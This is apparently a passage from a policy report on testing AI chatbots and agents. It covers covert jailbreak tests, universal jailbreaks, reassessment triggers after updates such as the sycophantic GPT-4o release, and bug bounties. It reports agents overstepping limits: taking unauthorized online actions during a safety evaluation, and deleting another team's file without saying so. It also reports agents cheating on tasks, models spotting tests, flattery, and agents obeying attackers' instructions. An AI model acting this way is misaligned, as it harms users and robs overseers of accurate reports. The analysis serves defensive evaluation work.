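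OpenAI also reviewed the conversations itself and decided that three of the 325 ChatGPT responses, or about 0.9%, fell short of its current policy, according to Brinsa. GAO's judgment that ChatGPT had provided a usable plan can still be correct, because three responses may be enough to supply the missing pieces, and an attacker can also assemble a plan from responses that each seem harmless.

GAO ran only one test on each platform, so its results can't show how often such an attempt would work. If all four tests had the same chance of success, four successes would be evidence against a chance much below 47%, because at 47% all four would succeed only about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The evidence for any one platform is much weaker, since a method that works only 5% of the time will sometimes work on the first try. The results also can't be used to rank the products, because GAO withheld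 their names and didn't test any platform with both scenarios.

GAO says that the information wasn't new, and that the platforms put it together within hours rather than weeks or months. But the test also had no comparison group of similar investigators doing the same task with only a search engine and a library, so we know that chatbots can help with such a plan but not how much time they save or how much better they make it.

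A better experiment would randomly give some volunteers a chatbot and the internet, and others only the internet. Experts would then grade the volunteers' plans without knowing who had used the chatbot. The research organization RAND used a similar design in a 2024 study of planning for biological attacks, and found no statistically significant difference between the groups. The models in that study are now out of date, so the result is weak evidence about current products, but the method would still work.

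The missing comparison matters more for deciding how strict a law should be than for deciding whether the safeguards need repair. The companies had set up safeguards against this kind of help, and GAO got past them on all four platforms. Gunmen in Florida and Canada have already used AI to plan mass shootings, according to authorities cited by ABC News.

The slow publication is also a problem. GAO tested the products in the spring, dated its report October 16 and released it on November 18. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the work, plans hearings in January. Seven months is normal for an auditor informing Congress but much too long for a safety program. ABC News says that GAO shared its findings with the companies on request. A permanent program should send each company its own results within days, whether or not it asks.

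### Tests by AISI and CAISI

AISI measures how hard it is to get past a product's safeguards. Its testers look for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many different harmful requests. In December 2025 the institute reported that it had found one in every system it had tested. But for two models released six months apart, the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours.

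A pass-or-fail result would have hidden that improvement, because both models failed. The time it takes to find a trick that works is an imperfect measure, since it depends on who is looking and whether someone has already published one. But seven hours of expert work will deter many more people than 10 minutes will, and a government could track this time from one version to the next.

Most of AISI's safeguard work depends on the companies' help. Between May and August 2025, OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards, models with the guardrails removed, and access to its internal safety monitors, CyberScoop reports. Anthropic gave British and American government researchers access to its models and to the classifier it uses to detect jailbreaks. Anthropic said one universal jailbreak the testers found led it to restructure its safeguards instead of just blocking that method. An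 outsider with an ordinary account might have found the same jailbreak, but would have had trouble showing which weakness in the design allowed it.

In 2025 the American counterpart, CAISI, also tested a released product, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, with the developer's cooperation. The agent can use a computer for its user. According to OpenAI, CAISI found two security flaws that together let an attacker take over the agent's session about half the time, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. One flaw was in ordinary software and the other in the AI, so a team that tested only the model would have missed the combination.

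CAISI can test models without their developers' permission if the weights are public. In 2025 it evaluated several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. GovConExec reports that the DeepSeek model tested with a common jailbreak complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's agents were also 12 times as likely as the American ones to obey an attacker's instructions, for example by sending phishing emails in a simulated environment.

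CAISI ran downloaded copies of the DeepSeek models on its own servers. This was a sensible way to test them, since many businesses use them like that, but it didn't test DeepSeek's own app, which could have done better if it had good filters. The results also call for some caution because the US government openly wants American AI to win customers from its Chinese rivals. In the same evaluation, CAISI also compared costs and counted how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives. The gap between 94% and 8% is too large to dismiss as bias, but a safety tester would be more believable if it didn't also promote one side's products.

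Government tests can cause harm. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, by Stokel-Walker, reports that agents running on the two companies' models took unauthorized actions online during a British safety evaluation in 2026. An agency could prevent this by giving agents imitation websites instead of the real internet, but models can use such imitations to detect that they are being tested. Governments should accept the less realistic test for agents that can do serious damage, and I expect most will.

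### Gray Swan's public tracker

Governments test a few products and publish irregularly, while the security company Gray Swan covers many more. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, has reports on 78 model releases and uses 17 sets of tests. The table shows how often a single jailbreak attempt succeeds against three recent models in these tests. The last two columns apply the formula above to 50 attempts, assuming the attempts are independent.

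| Model | Chemical weapons, one attempt | Biological weapons, one attempt | Chemical, at least once in 50 | Biological, at least once in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 51% | 77% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 69% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 95% | 96% |

The independence assumption is doubtful. Gray Swan runs public competitions to collect attacks for its tests. In one held in November 2026, participants made 5.7 million attempts against 26 models and succeeded in 2.8% of them. If every attempt had the same 2.8% chance, 94% of people who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, or 26%, succeeded at all. Some people may have given up after a few messages, but the successful ones averaged about 133 successes each, so skill or a good method probably mattered a lot. The last two columns of the table therefore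 probably overstate the danger from a typical user and understate the danger from an expert.

The tracker also measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, with rates ranging from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't mention it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios, with each variant repeated five times. This is enough to distinguish a model that rarely cheats from one that usually does, but five attempts have only about a 10% chance of revealing a fault that occurs 2% of the time in a particular scenario.

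Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train their models on them. This also prevents outsiders from checking the questions, and a company that runs a closed model on its own servers still receives them whenever Gray Swan tests it. A government copying this approach would therefore need to keep writing new questions. It would also need to test consumer products, because the tracker lists results by model, and a company may put the same model behind strict filters in one app and almost none in another.

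### Covert or cooperative testing

Covert testing is the better way to find out what customers actually get, because it doesn't require the company's permission and the company can't prepare for it. Cooperative testing is much better for explaining a failure. After GAO's tests, one company suspended the covert account and two others deleted parts of the conversations. GAO could not tell whether safeguards or errors caused the deletions, according to Brinsa. Someone with access to the logs could probably have found out quickly.

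When testing depends on a company's cooperation, however, the company can decide which model the testers see, how long they have access, and what they may publish. In discussing Anthropic, *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether evaluations on these terms provide meaningful oversight. Testers may also soften their criticism so that they are invited back. *Factbox-What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft* (Rozen and Godoy) reports that the US government gets access to unreleased models through a cooperative program, which it has extended to those three companies.

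During a covert test, a company's security staff may mistake a government investigator for a terrorist, ban the account and call the police. They might also spend days investigating the tester instead of real criminals. The agency could reduce these risks by giving a court or inspector a sealed list of its accounts before the test. If police got involved, the court or inspector could quickly confirm who owned the account, and afterward the company could use the list to find the test conversations in its logs.

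A government would do best to use both methods and compare them, just as Europe kept its laboratory test when it added the road test. Suppose testers run the same 1,000 conversations through covert accounts and through a copy the company supplied, and find 40 failures in the live product and 10 in the copy. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large if the two were the same. The company might be cheating, but it might also have supplied last month's filters by mistake, or be giving different customers different versions as an experiment. To rule out simple causes, testers should run both sets on the same days, in random order, from several accounts. If the gap remains, the company should have to explain it, and the agency should not rely on any result from the copy until it does.

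## Reassessment when the system or its use changes

A safety test result can go out of date when the company changes the product, or when the people using it and their reasons for using it change. A year after testers examine a chatbot mainly as a writing aid, it may be answering millions of medical questions.

A *reassessment trigger* is a specified change to the system or its use that requires a new test. Without one, the company decides case by case whether an old result still holds, often while rushing to release something.

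### New uses for old medicines

Regulators approve a medicine for a particular use, or *indication*. A company that wants to market it for another disease has to apply again, with evidence for the new use. But doctors may prescribe it *off-label*, for a use the regulator hasn't approved. In 2001 about a fifth of prescriptions from American office-based doctors were off-label.

The FDA had approved the appetite suppressants fenfluramine and phentermine separately, for short-term use. The drugs did not change, but in the 1990s doctors began prescribing them together, often for many months. No one was required to test the combination, even as it became popular. In 1996 Americans received more than 18 million prescriptions for the two drugs. In July 1997 doctors reported heart valve disease in 24 women who had taken both, and the manufacturer withdrew fenfluramine that September.

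Many off-label drug uses are safe. In a 2016 study of about 46,000 patients in Quebec, adverse events were about 44% more common with off-label use than with approved use, but off-label uses backed by strong scientific evidence were about as safe as approved ones. A new use is therefore a good reason to look for evidence, but not proof that anyone is being harmed.

### Changes agreed in advance

Makers of medical devices normally need the FDA's permission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is slow for AI software that the maker wants to retrain often. Since 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will develop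 and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The maker can then make those changes without asking again.

The FDA illustrates the limits of such plans with invented devices:

| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| **Intensive care alarm** | Retraining that cuts false alarms and still catches about as many emergencies | Predicting an emergency before it begins |
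| **Skin lesion software for doctors** | Use on two more smartphones with good enough cameras | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
| **Ventilator software** | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, checked against a different standard from the one in the plan |

In the first example, the maker retrains the alarm to improve one ability and finds it has gained another. This also happens with general AI models. The patient version of the skin software performs much the same analysis as the doctors' version, but the FDA treats it as a new risk because no doctor sees the result before the patient does.

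The lung diagnosis software Fibresolve has already gone through an update of this kind. The new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, according to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*. But only 28 of the 168 machine learning-enabled devices authorized in 2024 had a plan for such updates, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

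These plans suit devices with a narrow purpose and a measurable right answer. A chatbot has neither, so no plan could cover everything a new model might do. A developer could still write a plan for routine changes, such as updating a filter, and agree in advance on the tests and the pass mark.

### Substantial modification in EU law

The EU's AI Act similarly treats a high-risk system as new, and requires a new assessment, after a *substantial modification*. This is a change after release that the original assessment didn't foresee, and that either affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage in the Act, gives a change of operating system as an example. It exempts changes that result from a system continuing to learn after release, if the provider planned and assessed them beforehand.

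*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) applies the definition of substantial modification to a retailer that uses AI to rank job applicants. If the retailer starts using the system to choose existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, it has probably made a substantial modification. The answer is less clear if the retailer only retrains the system on recent applications, which might make it less accurate for some groups, or lowers the score needed for an interview. The same is true if the vendor switches to a newer general-purpose model. The answer depends largely on how broadly the provider wrote the original assessment, so providers have an incentive to foresee as many changes as they can.

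Schnurr also describes a hospital in which one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery. A second system uses the score to recommend anesthetic doses, and a third uses it to set how readily an alarm sounds on the ward. The maker of the first system retrains it, within an approved plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. The same score now describes a different kind of patient, so the alarm system may work less well even though nobody has changed it. Reviewers would miss this problem if the rules had them examine each system separately.

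The definition of substantial modification fits general chatbots badly because they usually have no original assessment for a specific purpose to compare a change with. A company that builds a recruiting tool on a chatbot becomes responsible for a high-risk system. It is less clear whether a company also becomes responsible if its personnel staff just start using the office chatbot to compare résumés. In June 2026, Schnurr was still waiting for the Commission's guidelines on substantial modification.

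Under the Commission's guidance, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally counts as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. This threshold makes little sense as a safety trigger, because rewriting a system prompt takes no training and can change every answer. The EU's Joint Research Centre has examined ways to measure the change in a model's behavior instead, which would be closer to what a safety regulator needs to know.

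### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that it was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail what went wrong. The company had combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and new training based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the part of the training that had limited flattery.

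OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results than to the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

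The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal data had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. That is fast compared with a drug withdrawal, but the product reached far more people in that time than most drugs ever do.

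A rule that only required a retest after every change to the weights would not have prevented this, since OpenAI did retest but had no test for sycophancy. A trigger based on use might have helped more. OpenAI says that people had begun to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, much more than a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus of its safety work. Flattery can be dangerous when someone is deciding whether to stop taking medication, while it is only irritating when they want help with a spreadsheet. If OpenAI had reviewed its tests as more people sought personal advice, it would have had a better chance of adding one for sycophancy in time.

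### Updates that nobody announces

OpenAI didn't announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and outsiders had no official record to consult. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had used a trick to get the model to output its system prompt, then compared it with the prompt after the rollback to look for the cause.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines how much companies tell the public about such changes. It scores nine companies that sell access to their own models on 29 questions, using public documents and ordinary access to the products. The average score was 44%. Cohere (about 63%) and OpenAI (about 62%) scored highest, and Meta (22%) scored lowest.

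| What an outsider might want | Companies that provide it |
|---|---|
| Dated or numbered versions of models | 9 of 9 |
| Safety results with numbers | 7 of 9 |
| A list showing which version a general name, such as "gpt-5", currently points to | 2 of 9 |
| Release notes that point out changes relevant to safety | 2 of 9 |
| A safety report that names the exact version tested | 1 of 9 |
| The exact version behind the company's chatbot | 0 of 7 |
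| A way to check that the live product is the one tested | 0 of 9 |

Most of these companies publish serious safety tests, but customers can't confirm that the results describe the system they are using. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. The same model can also behave differently depending on who hosts it. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, adds content filters that OpenAI's own service for developers doesn't have.

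One person did the scoring, although a co-author then checked the evidence. The study also measured disclosure, so it can't show how often companies change their products secretly or whether the changes make them less safe. A low score may just mean poor paperwork, but that is still a problem for a regulator, who can't tell whether anyone has retested the product.

Developers could keep better records of system versions. The hosting company Replicate identifies each version of a model by a code computed from its contents, so any alteration produces a different code. A developer could compute a similar code for the whole deployed system, including the system prompt and filters, without revealing them. Inspectors would still have to check that the developer's servers were running the version it claimed.

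Publishing every change would help attackers by revealing when a filter has become weaker. It would be sensible to give the regulator a confidential log of changes and notify the public whenever users are likely to see different behavior.

### What developers have promised

The leading developers' safety frameworks contain retesting conditions, mainly for capabilities that could lead to a catastrophe.

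The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers new frontier models and agents that are substantially more capable than earlier ones. It also covers significant changes in how the company offers an existing model, such as releasing its weights or adding major features, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. It covers smaller updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability.

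Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a new assessment after six months of accumulated improvements or a fourfold increase in *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for better training methods. Its February 2026 version relies more on regular risk reports, published every three to six months. Google DeepMind's first framework, published in 2024, set a goal of testing models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training. Later versions dropped those numbers.

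The EU's voluntary code of practice is broader. Developers that sign it agree to update their safety reports when a model gains tools, when its use changes materially, or after serious incidents and near misses. They must generally update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months. California requires large developers to publish risk assessments for a "substantially modified" model, but the law sets no measurable threshold for substantial modification.

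Most of these conditions let the company decide whether a change is significant. A company can misjudge this in good faith, as OpenAI did when it expected the GPT-4o update to be subtle. The frameworks would also have done little about sycophancy, because it isn't a catastrophic capability.

### A workable list of triggers

Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers. A jump in capability would require a full new evaluation, a measurable drift in behavior would require updated documents, and a change to a component such as a filter would require an entry in a log. They offer their thresholds only as illustrations. All three concern the product, so a regulator would need to add triggers for changes in its use. A fuller list could look like this (again, the numbers are only examples):

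| Trigger | Example of a stated condition | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| **Component change** | New weights, system prompt, tool, filter or memory feature | The whole product, compared with the last version that passed a full test |
| **Capability gain** | A score 10 points higher on a test of a dangerous skill, or a skill the old version lacked | Misuse of that skill, with expert attackers |
| **New user group** | Opening the product to children, or launching it in another language | Conversations typical of that group |
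| **Growth in a sensitive use** | Medical conversations up by a quarter since the last test | Safety in that use, including new kinds of question |
| **Cluster of incidents** | Six similar reports in a month, when two is normal | Whether testers can reproduce the harm, and how often |
| **Elapsed time** | Six months since the last full test | The old tests, plus new ones for new attacks |

If two reports a month is normal and they arrive independently, six or more will turn up by chance in only about 2% of months. News coverage could also produce a cluster, as it did with thyroxine in New Zealand, but the retest would help show whether the product had changed. A single report of a death should be enough to trigger a retest.

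The time limit is meant to catch changes that the other triggers miss. Coleman and Pencina (2025), in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, suggest retesting some medical AI at lengthening intervals, which would expose unstable devices early and cost little for stable ones. They would reuse the maker's original test data to save money. Reusing test data is riskier for chatbots, because a developer may have trained the new version on the old questions, even by accident.

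### Detecting a shift in use

Suppose 4% of a chatbot's conversations were medical when testers last examined it. The company now classifies a random sample of 10,000 conversations each week, with the privacy protections described earlier for usage records. If nothing has changed, the sample should contain about 400 medical conversations. The standard deviation is

√(10,000 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 20

so about 95% of weeks should fall between 360 and 440. One week the count is 480. This is four standard deviations above the expected number, and chance alone would produce a count that high less than once in 10,000 weeks.

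The calculation accounts only for chance variation in the sample. Real use also rises and falls with flu seasons and school holidays. If past counts have typically varied by 40 from week to week, 480 is much less surprising. The company should also check whether it has recently changed the classifier, since a new one may label more conversations as medical.

The baseline should be the share at the last full test, not last week's. If medical use grows by a tenth of a percentage point a week, each week adds only about 10 conversations to the sample, too few to notice, but after 40 weeks the share will have doubled. With the last full test as the baseline, the count would exceed the original 400 by three standard deviations after about six weeks.

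Even a real shift may be harmless. If students go on vacation and total traffic falls by a sixth, the medical share rises from 4% to 4.8% even though the number of medical conversations stays the same. The number may also grow because more people ask simple questions about hay fever, which the product already answers well. But if many of the new conversations come from people adjusting their own insulin, the old test may be a poor guide to how the product handles them. Someone therefore has to check what the new conversations are about before deciding how much to retest.

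### Setting the thresholds

A regulator needs one threshold for whether a change is real and another for whether it matters.

The right threshold for an alarm depends on how many comparisons the company makes. If it tracks 50 kinds of use every week, it makes 2,600 comparisons a year. An alarm set at two standard deviations above normal would go off by chance about 59 times a year, while one set at three would do so three or four times. Three standard deviations is probably a reasonable threshold, since someone can investigate four false alarms a year.

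But in a large enough sample, almost any change is statistically clear. With a million conversations instead of 10,000, a rise from 4% to 4.1% would be five standard deviations. The second threshold should therefore be based on the possible harm. Suppose testers ran 30,000 medical conversations and found no dangerous answers. By the rule of three, the failure rate is probably below 1 in 10,000. If the product has 100 million conversations a day and 4% are medical, it could give up to 400 dangerous answers a day. Suppose the regulator requires more evidence once the possible number reaches 500. That happens at 5 million medical conversations a day, or 5% of the product's traffic.

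In this example, someone should read a sample of the week's 480 medical conversations, but their 4.8% share is still below the level that requires a full retest. If the sample contains a new and risky kind of question, the old failure rate no longer applies and the company should retest at once.

Setting these thresholds requires judging how much harm is acceptable, which statistics can't determine. The regulator should set them before the results arrive, and make them lower for uses where a bad answer could kill someone.

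### Keeping up with weekly updates

One objection is that AI companies change their products too often to reassess them after every change. If every new system prompt needed weeks of expert testing, a company could not release weekly updates. It might also postpone safety improvements to avoid the testing.

But most updates don't need the most expensive test. Kellogg and colleagues suggest two levels of monitoring for hospitals, with frequent automated checks and human review of the cases they flag. A regulator could add a third level for major changes:

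| Level | When | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Automated check** | Every change | Software runs and grades thousands of conversations | Hours |
| **Focused review** | The automated results get worse, a filter becomes looser, or a sensitive use grows | People read the answers and write new tests for the affected area | Days |
| **Full reassessment** | A large capability gain, a new user group or a serious cluster of incidents | Outside experts test the whole product | Weeks |

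OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Even if each had needed a focused review, a company of its size could have managed the work.

The automated check has to be large enough to detect a problem. If an update doubles the rate of bad answers from 1% to 2%, a test of 1,000 conversations on each version would find about 10 bad answers from the old version and 20 from the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 5,000 conversations on each, the test would find about 50 and 100, a difference that would almost never arise by chance.

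It should also compare each version with the last one that passed a full test. If every weekly update raises the failure rate by 2% of its previous level, no single update will look important, but after a year the rate will be 2.8 times as high. In the FDA's example of the intensive care alarm, the maker must likewise compare each retrained version with the original device.

Automated tests find only the faults that someone thought to test for, and a company may tune its product to pass them. Keeping some questions secret, as Gray Swan does, would help, but Abraham and Bucknall don't expect it to solve the problem completely. The GPT-4o case supports giving human testers the power to delay a release when something seems wrong, even if they can't yet measure it. A slow rollout would also help. If OpenAI had given the update to 1% of users for the first few days and watched for complaints,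 far fewer people would have received the flattering version.

Emergency repairs need an exception. OpenAI's late-night change to the system prompt was itself an update, and requiring the company to wait for a review would have prolonged the harm. A company should be free to tighten a safeguard or return to an earlier tested version immediately, as long as it records the change and runs the tests afterward.

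## What software bug bounties have shown

In a *bug bounty*, a company lets outsiders attack its software and pays only those who find a flaw it didn't know about, whereas GAO paid its investigators whether or not they found anything. Netscape pioneered the practice in 1995 with a bounty for its web browser, according to *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023). Google, Microsoft, Apple and many other companies now run their own. HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for others, had handled $100 million in payments by May 2020.

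### From a flaw to a payment

Suppose a customer of an online pharmacy notices that the web address of her order ends in 48213. She changes the last digit and sees a stranger's prescription. If the pharmacy has a bounty, the next steps are roughly these:

1. She reads the program's *scope*, which lists the websites it covers, the kinds of flaw it pays for and the testing methods it allows. The rules probably tell her to stop after one stranger's record.
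2. She submits a report with the exact steps, so that someone else can repeat them.
3. Staff at the pharmacy, or at a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, sort the reports, which is called *triage*. They reject those that are wrong or out of scope, and set aside duplicates of flaws they already know about.
4. They rate the flaw's severity. Many programs use a standard score from 0 to 10, based on how easy the attack is and how much damage it could do.
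5. The pharmacy pays her from a published table of rewards. Usually only the first person to report a flaw gets paid.
6. The pharmacy's engineers fix the website.
7. She or the pharmacy may then publish an account of the flaw.

*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google sets bug bounty rewards. Google's tables give maximum rewards, and reviewers adjust each payment based on factors such as how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how good the report is. Most reports don't lead to any work for the product teams.

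### Hack the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense ran the federal government's first bug bounty from April 18 to May 12, 2016. It hired HackerOne to run the program, partly to reassure hackers who feared the department was collecting their names for a database. The results below come from the Department of Defense, Dark Reading's *'Hack The Pentagon' Paid 117 Hackers Who Found Bugs In DoD Websites*, and *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites* by the US Digital Service, a government technology team.

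| Hack the Pentagon | |
|---|---|
| Registered participants | 1,410 |
| Participants who sent at least one report | 252 |
| Reports | 1,189 |
| Valid flaws, not counting duplicates | 138 |
| Participants paid | 117 |
| Size of payments | $100 to $15,000 |
| Total cost | $150,000, about half of it bounties |

The first report arrived after 13 minutes. About 12% of the reports (138) described a valid new flaw, at a cost of just under $1,100 per flaw. The department had missed all of these flaws in its earlier security tests, and it fixed every one.

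The department estimated that an outside firm would have charged more than $1 million for a similar audit, but nobody commissioned one, so the saving is only a guess. The $150,000 was the contract price and presumably excluded the cost of the department's own staff, who held daily calls and stood by to make repairs. The program covered only some public websites.

The department then drafted a permanent policy telling hackers how to report flaws legally when no bounty was running. In September 2020 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) extended the idea to civilian agencies through its *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*. Most agencies had 180 days to publish a *vulnerability disclosure policy*, according to SoS-VO's *CISA Pushes Vulnerability Disclosure Policies*. According to HackerOne's summary, *CISA Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, the policy must list the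 systems that outsiders may test and the methods they may use, explain how to send a report, and promise not to recommend or pursue legal action. Such a policy doesn't offer payment, so an agency needs someone to read the reports but no budget for rewards.

### Names, coordinators and deadlines

When a program used by thousands of companies has a flaw, all of them need to know about it, and they need a common name for it. The research organization MITRE maintains a public list called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which gives each flaw a number. The Heartbleed flaw in a widely used encryption library, for example, is CVE-2014-0160. A hospital can use the number to check whether a supplier's warning and its own security scan refer to the same flaw, much as MedDRA lets drug regulators count reports of the same side effect together.

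The CVE list is incomplete. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) describes research on "silent" fixes, in which open-source developers repair a security flaw without requesting a CVE number or warning anyone. Users then have no particular reason to install the update quickly.

A coordinating center can step in when the person who found a flaw can't get an answer from the software's owner, or when the same flaw affects dozens of manufacturers. The oldest, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, dates from 1988. It contacts the companies privately and tries to get them to release their fixes at the same time.

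In *coordinated disclosure*, the finder keeps the flaw private while the owner fixes it, usually up to a deadline. The CERT Coordination Center normally allows 45 days, and Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in many companies' software, normally allows 90. Without a deadline, an owner could ignore the report indefinitely. But if the finder publishes the flaw at the deadline and the fix isn't ready, attackers get instructions for exploiting it before users can repair it. CISA publishes a catalog of flaws that attackers are known to have used, which helps organizations decide what to fix first.

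### What a flaw costs

Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, examined three years of bounties for two web browsers.

| | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | About $580,000 | About $570,000 |
| Bounties paid | 501 | 190 |
| Average cost per bounty | About $1,160 | About $3,000 |
| Share of patched flaws that came from the program | 28% | 24% |

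According to Network Computing, they compared this with an employee who costs $150,000 a year including overheads. To match Chrome's cost per flaw, that employee would have to find about 130 flaws a year, or one every two working days. Matching Firefox's would take about one a week. Few people could keep up either pace, so the bounties look cheaper than hiring someone to find the flaws.

The comparison is less favorable once it includes triage. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, cite an analysis of public programs on HackerOne and Bugcrowd that put the average cost at $85,000 a year for 156 flaws, or about $545 each. That figure left out platform fees, program management and the time staff spent sorting reports.

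Suppose an engineer who costs $75 an hour needs two hours to check each report. If 15% of reports are valid, checking costs $1,000 per valid flaw. If 5% are valid, it costs $3,000, which is more than the average Chrome bounty. The 5% rate is realistic for a famous company. According to Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019), only 4% to 5% of reports to the public programs of Google, Facebook and GitHub qualified for payment. Trail of Bits is a security consultancy that competes with bounties, which may bias its account, but even in Hack the Pentagon, which vetted its participants, only 12% of reports were valid.

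Bounties are better value because outsiders tend to find different kinds of flaw from a company's own staff, so the two groups complement each other. Atefi and colleagues compared the groups using 25,358 valid reports about Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and 6,066 about Firefox. The kinds of flaw reported and the parts of the code affected differed significantly between outsiders and staff. For Chromium, staff most often reported code that reads or writes outside its assigned memory, while outsiders most often reported code that uses memory after releasing it.

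A bounty can also change how software makers behave. *Strategic Interaction Between Crowd and In-house Contributions* found that the Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards people who find flaws in shared software projects, reduced bug-finding by the projects' own contributors. In the theoretical model in *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024), companies with bounties release software earlier and with more flaws. A regulator shouldn't accept a bounty as a substitute for testing before release.

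### What happens as a program ages

The easy flaws go first. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programs on HackerOne and found that most discoveries came in an initial peak within weeks of launch. After that, the typical rate of discovery fell roughly in proportion to

1 / *t*^0.4

where *t* is the time since launch. If a program follows this curve from its first week, it will find flaws at about 40% of the initial rate in week 10 and 16% in week 100. Some programs didn't follow it. Twitter's kept finding flaws at an almost constant rate.

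Sridhar and Ng found a similar decline in HackerOne's own records, which include private programs. Allowing for other differences, a program at the 75th percentile of age received 2.56 fewer valid reports a month than one at the 25th, a large drop given that the median program received only four. Sridhar and Ng suggest that a company can counter the decline by opening more of its software to testing.

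A falling number of reports may mean that the software is getting safer, or that fewer people are looking. Maillart and colleagues found that researchers leave for newer bounty programs, where the next flaw is easier to find. Later flaws paid more on average, but not enough to make up for the extra difficulty. Unlike a test with a known number of attempts, a bounty program doesn't record how many people looked and found nothing, so a month without reports could mean that a hundred experts failed or that nobody tried.

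### Who earns the money

In *Platform Openness*, Zrahia, Markovich and Kretschmer (2025) analyzed more than 480,000 submissions to Bugcrowd between 2012 and mid-2021. In programs that offered money, 18.5% of submissions earned a payment. Of the 31,754 people who had submitted a report, 17.5% were ever paid. The top 100 sent 23% of the submissions and earned 44% of the money, and the top ten earned almost 14%.

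Most people, then, hunt for bounties as a hobby or to build a reputation. This may explain why Sridhar and Ng found that raising bounties by 10% brought in only about 1% to 2% more valid reports. The study couldn't adjust for how serious each flaw was. Ng also worked at HackerOne, which benefits if small companies believe they can run a bounty cheaply.

Severity matters a great deal. In July 2024 Google raised its top reward for flaws in its most sensitive products from $31,337 to $101,010. Wang and colleagues, most of them at Google, compared the six months after the change with the eighteen months before it. Reports of exceptional quality rose from 1.5 a month to 4.7, and the average payment for them rose from about $5,100 to $13,000. The number of newcomers barely changed, but a few of them were unusually productive, and experienced researchers turned to harder targets. Google's programs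 with unchanged rewards had no similar rise.

There are few of these flaws, and something else could have changed that summer. Still, the two studies are fairly consistent. Bigger rewards probably do little to attract the casual majority, but they can persuade the few experts to spend weeks on a difficult flaw.

### Do bounties prevent attacks?

Fixing a flaw prevents an attack only if a criminal would otherwise have found and used it. Nobody can observe this directly, so Atefi and colleagues counted how often a second researcher independently reported the same flaw. In the versions that ordinary people use, this happened to 8.6% of Chromium flaws and 9.3% of Firefox flaws. If criminals search about as well as bounty hunters, they would find some of the reported flaws before the fix, but probably not most of them.

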